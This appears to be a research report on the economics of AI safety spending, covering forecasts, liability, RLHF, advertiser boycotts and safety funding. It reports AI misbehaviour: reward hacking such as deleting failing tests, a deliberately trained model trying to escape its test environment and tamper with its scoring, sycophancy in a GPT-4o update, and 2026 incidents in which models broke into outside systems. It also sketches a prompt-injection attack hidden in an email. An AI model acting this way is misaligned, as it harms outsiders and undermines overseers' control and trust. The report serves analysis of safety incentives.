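| Writing business reports | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Fast |
| Tidying a stranger's home | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Slow |

Four of the five tasks score the same on demand, so demand doesn't distinguish coding from housework, and theorems score lowest. Ranking the tasks by verifiability and data together gets the top two and the bottom one right but puts driving ahead of business reports. General improvement in language models probably lifted report writing, and a mediocre report does less harm than a mediocre driver. Anyone scoring these tasks today knows how they turned out, so the good fit proves little, and forecasts are a fairer test.

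### Three forecasts

Forecasters can easily mistake a lack of progress for a lasting barrier. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* described some tasks on which AI had not yet improved much with scale, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. Within about a year, AI was solving famous open problems. The same study forecast that digital research would advance more than physical research by 2030, which fits the record so far.

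The following forecasts are this report's own, made in December 2026. In each, demand and verifiability point in different directions.

1. **Laundry, by 31 December 2028.** No robot on public sale will pass an independent test in which it takes mixed laundry from basket to drawer in homes it has never seen, without human help, on nine out of ten attempts. Probability: 75%. Millions of households would pay for such a robot, so demand suggests that companies will succeed. But each practice attempt takes real time, and a computer can't easily tell whether a robot has stretched a jumper.

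2. **Proofs about software, by 31 December 2027.** An AI system will write a machine-checked proof that a widely used program of at least 100,000 lines meets a published specification. Probability: 60%. Few customers pay for such proofs today, but a computer can check them cheaply. The main obstacle is writing the specification, because no program can check whether it captures what users want.

3. **Code that people would accept, by 31 December 2027.** In the next published study that scores the same software tasks both ways, the best model's success rate will be at least ten percentage points lower when experienced programmers judge the work than when automatic tests do. Probability: 70%. Customers pay for code they can use, so demand suggests that the gap will close. If it does, companies have probably found a way to turn programmers' judgement into a training score, and forecasters should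 give more weight to what customers want.

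## Which safety work customers pay for

Programmers who reject code that passes its tests are asking for a form of safety, because they want a model to do what they meant, not only what the tests check. Customers will pay for that, but they pay much less to protect people who never buy the product. Advertisers, businesses and governments also each mean something different by "safety".

### What a firm will pay to prevent

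A firm has a commercial reason to fund a safety measure when:

*added profit from sales + the firm's own losses avoided > cost of the measure*

A firm's own losses include refunds, repairs and lost customers. They don't include harm to outsiders unless somebody makes the firm pay for it. One example of such harm in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is sexual images that people make of others without their consent, which hurt the person shown rather than the seller or the buyer.

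Suppose an AI company could spend $30 million a year on a monitor to catch criminals who use its model to write malware (all figures here are invented). The monitor would bring in $8 million of profit from security-conscious customers, save the company $7 million in dealing with abuse, and prevent $60 million of damage to third parties. The total benefit would be $75 million, but the company would get only $15 million of it.

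| Situation | Company's yearly gain from the monitor | Does it build the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability or fine | $15 million | No |
| Courts make it pay for 40% of the damage to strangers | $15 million + $24 million = $39 million | Yes |
| Same liability, insured at a flat price | $15 million | No |
| Same liability, and the insurer charges $20 million less if there is a monitor | $35 million | Yes |
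| $100 million fine for having no monitor, with a 20% chance of getting caught | $35 million | Yes |

In this example, victims recover only part of their losses through the courts because many never learn which model a criminal used. Insurance helps only if the insurer checks for the monitor and sets its price accordingly. If the chance of getting caught fell to 10%, the fine would no longer be enough.

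Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a court can't collect more than a company has. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

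Companies may underinvest even in preventing ordinary mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, this hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's. Agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because each wants to take customers from the others. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit of a safer model. In Tsoy's analysis, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

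Tsoy also assumes that more safety training data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. If four times as much data halves the cost of accidents, a firm that bears only an eighth of that cost will collect a quarter of the data that would be best for everyone, and accidents will cost twice as much. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the gap should be wider.

This is theory, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment by AI companies. The main reason for optimism, which the report also gave, is that a company can lose its users' trust if its product is unsafe.

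### Following instructions and refusing abuse

The safety technique in greatest commercial demand is **training on human feedback**, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They were working on the safety problem of how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula.

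OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and reported the results in 2022 under the name InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, mostly for requests that customers had sent. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted these rankings:

*chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

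OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra safety training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for paying customers in January 2022, and later used a similar method for ChatGPT.

A model can follow instructions well without refusing harmful ones, though. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. Getting models to refuse took further work, and refusals have mixed commercial value. An airline doesn't want its chatbot to insult passengers, but someone who wants help committing fraud would pay for a model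 that doesn't refuse.

Training on what people like can also make a model less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said one cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

All paying customers help fund this work through the product's price. Companies don't publish the work's cost separately, and much of that cost falls within their budgets for expert data and practice tasks.

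### What advertisers paid for

In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' ads alongside extremist videos. The British government, AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and many others suspended their ads. Analysts at Nomura Instinet estimated that the boycott could cost Google $750 million, about 9% of the $8.15 billion that YouTube earned from advertising that year.

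That December, YouTube said Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules in 2018. If each cost $40,000 a year, an invented figure, they would cost about $400 million a year. The threatened loss alone could have justified that expense. YouTube also reported that machine learning was flagging 98% of the violent extremist videos it removed, so advertisers helped pay for early AI safety tools.

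Advertisers mainly wanted to keep their brands away from offensive videos. YouTube could often satisfy them by removing the ads and leaving the video up, which did not protect viewers. YouTube's advertising revenue rose 37% the following year.

Facebook was harder to pressure. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, but revenue still grew 22% year on year that quarter. Its 100 largest advertisers had provided only about 6% of revenue the year before. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed some of its rules on speech, and its revenue grew 22% that year.

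In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent around $5 billion on it in the previous year. That spending was nearly 4% of Meta's advertising revenue, but it also covered work unrelated to advertisers' complaints, such as finding fake accounts and complying with the law.

### Business data and hijacked agents

Businesses pay most readily for protection against their own losses. In a **prompt injection** attack, an outsider hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. For example, an email to a company's accounts department might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to forward recent invoices to another address. The agent may obey because it receives its employer's instructions and the email as one stream of text.

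Customers pay for defences against attacks on AI systems because they are usually the victims. In August and September 2025, the security companies SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and F5 agreed to buy start-ups that protect AI systems, for a reported total of about $690 million. The buyers expected businesses to keep paying for this protection.

Customers may resist a safeguard that mainly protects others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised to keep none of it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's reason was that a sophisticated attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless by itself. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may hold their data, and many customers found the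 policy hard to accept.

Mowshowitz gives several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, including the retention policy, stronger competition and some unpopular models. Anthropic designed a replacement for the policy with more than 100 customers and announced it on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Businesses can store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans it for misuse. OpenAI had announced a similar system a month earlier, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

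Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, so it funds development from its general revenue, while customers pay their cloud providers for storage. The redesign kept a safeguard that customers might otherwise have avoided by choosing another supplier. But warnings now go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. This works well if someone has stolen an employee's password, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic also let eligible customers go back to storing nothing until the new system was ready, although it had said that effective detection required stored data.

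### Research that few customers order

A retailer that buys a customer service agent has little reason to pay for research on whether a much more capable model might deceive its developers, escape their control or help someone make a biological weapon. The retailer would bear a tiny share of the harm, and would benefit from the research even if someone else paid for it. Company managers, donors and governments fund this research instead.

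OpenAI made the best-known corporate promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never came close to that share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more GPUs. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

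According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the 20% pledge had covered safety work across the whole company. OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, Kahn reports, so nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the pledge.

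Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the pledged computing would soon have been a small share of its total. OpenAI has put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge meant setting aside a fifth of the 2023 capacity, that would have been about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

Anthropic's managers have more legal freedom than those of an ordinary corporation to spend on safety at shareholders' expense. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. However, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that balance, not other people harmed by a model.

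Estimates of total spending depend heavily on what is counted. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in capabilities at more than $100 billion, and gives the ratio as 100 or 150 to one. This is a rough guess at best, since dividing $100 billion by its own safety figures gives 80 to 143. The ratio would be at least 590 to one if investment in capabilities instead included everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on data centres and equipment in 2026. The ratio would fall sharply if safety spending included Meta's $5 billion for safety and security.

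Staff counts have the same problem. Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at organisations working mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. Neither figure includes the thousands of content moderators or the engineers who train models to follow instructions. By either estimate, the safety work with the least commercial demand employs far fewer people than YouTube and Meta each hired to check posts and videos.

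Public and charitable grants are small by the industry's standards.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | £100 million | Starting what became the AI Security Institute |
| US government, 2024 | $10 million | The US AI Safety Institute |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $40 million | A call for technical safety research |
| UK government and partners, 2025 | £15 million | Grants for research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend |

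Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has long been the largest charitable funder of research on catastrophic AI risks. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Social media advertising has therefore paid for a good deal of this research, although advertisers did not request it.

Companies can also choose safety research that is useful sooner. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, would focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, but had made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in its products, though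 Lindsey wrote that they were not reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team's shift looks like the effect of commercial pressure, since monitors help protect products and a full theory of neural networks doesn't. It also fits technology push, because the team moved towards the methods that were working. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years would also want quick results, even without customers.

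### Do agents have to be trustworthy to sell?

Optimists argue that this division between paid and unpaid safety work will disappear. A business won't let an agent run its payroll unless it trusts the agent, so developers will have to solve alignment to sell their best products.

The best evidence that customers pay for some safety work comes from **reward hacking**, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. A coding model might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Customers dislike that, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it.

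Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that links this ordinary defect to more dangerous behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Spending money to make agents work honestly may therefore also somewhat reduce the risk of losing control of them, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

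The optimistic argument works less well for rare failures, because buyers seldom see them. Suppose an agent seriously harms an outsider once in every million tasks. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of seeing such a failure in a given year. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million, the business would need to observe about 3 million tasks without a failure. If the developer's agents do a billion tasks a year across all customers, they would cause about 1,000 of these failures annually. Customers comparing two agents will notice if one writes better code, but not if the other is a tenth as likely to cause serious harm.

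Buyers also want agents they can trust to serve them, and Anthropic lost a customer over safeguards that protect outsiders. The US military wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic would accept. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

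### After the 2026 incidents

Events in 2026 tested how buyers respond to failures that harm outsiders. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. OpenAI, Meta and Google also reported incidents in which their models got into outside systems during tests.

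Customers could hardly have found these failures themselves. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and used software to examine 9.2 million of them more closely to confirm that there were four incidents of this severity. An earlier search had missed one of the incidents, and the company's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

There is little sign that customers left after learning of the break-ins. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8% of businesses using Ramp's payment services paid Anthropic in October, up 1.1 percentage points in a month. The share paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. Sales might have grown faster without the break-ins. Customers had some reason to be calm, because the models in the tests ran without the cyber safeguards that come with the products. Still, businesses that objected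 to a 30-day data policy got Anthropic to change it within three months, and there was no comparable campaign over the break-ins.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers until it had new rules for them, stopped some riskier training for several weeks, and built software to block escape attempts as they happen. When it recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

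Some of the most expensive work began in April, before Anthropic discovered any of the incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If we assume each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost about $19 million, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, though delaying the features may have cost more. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to do this work because it protected customers' data and the company's own models from theft.

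Slowing down development is much harder to sell. If a new model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 10%, delaying it by a month would cost the company about $565 million, and competitors could take some of the customers. Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down when safety requires it, but Mowshowitz concludes from its stock-market filing that it won't slow down alone.

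Outside evaluators could make rare failures more visible to buyers, insurers and courts. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate the incidents, though it didn't hire METR in the usual sense. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. METR has traditionally relied on donations, so philanthropists have been paying for these inspections, whereas a bank's customers would expect the bank or its regulator to fund similar ones.

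Securities law has so far created demand for information about AI's risks to investors. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, which gives the company a reason to be thorough. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

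Governments have begun to ask for more. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, some involving US government websites. It reported that the company had briefed the White House and notified each agency. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

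Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic's fine could reach about $138 million based on 2025 revenue, and could exceed $1 billion based on 2026 revenue, enough to justify a good deal of safety work that no customer has ordered. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like these, in which case the expected fine for such incidents would be zero.
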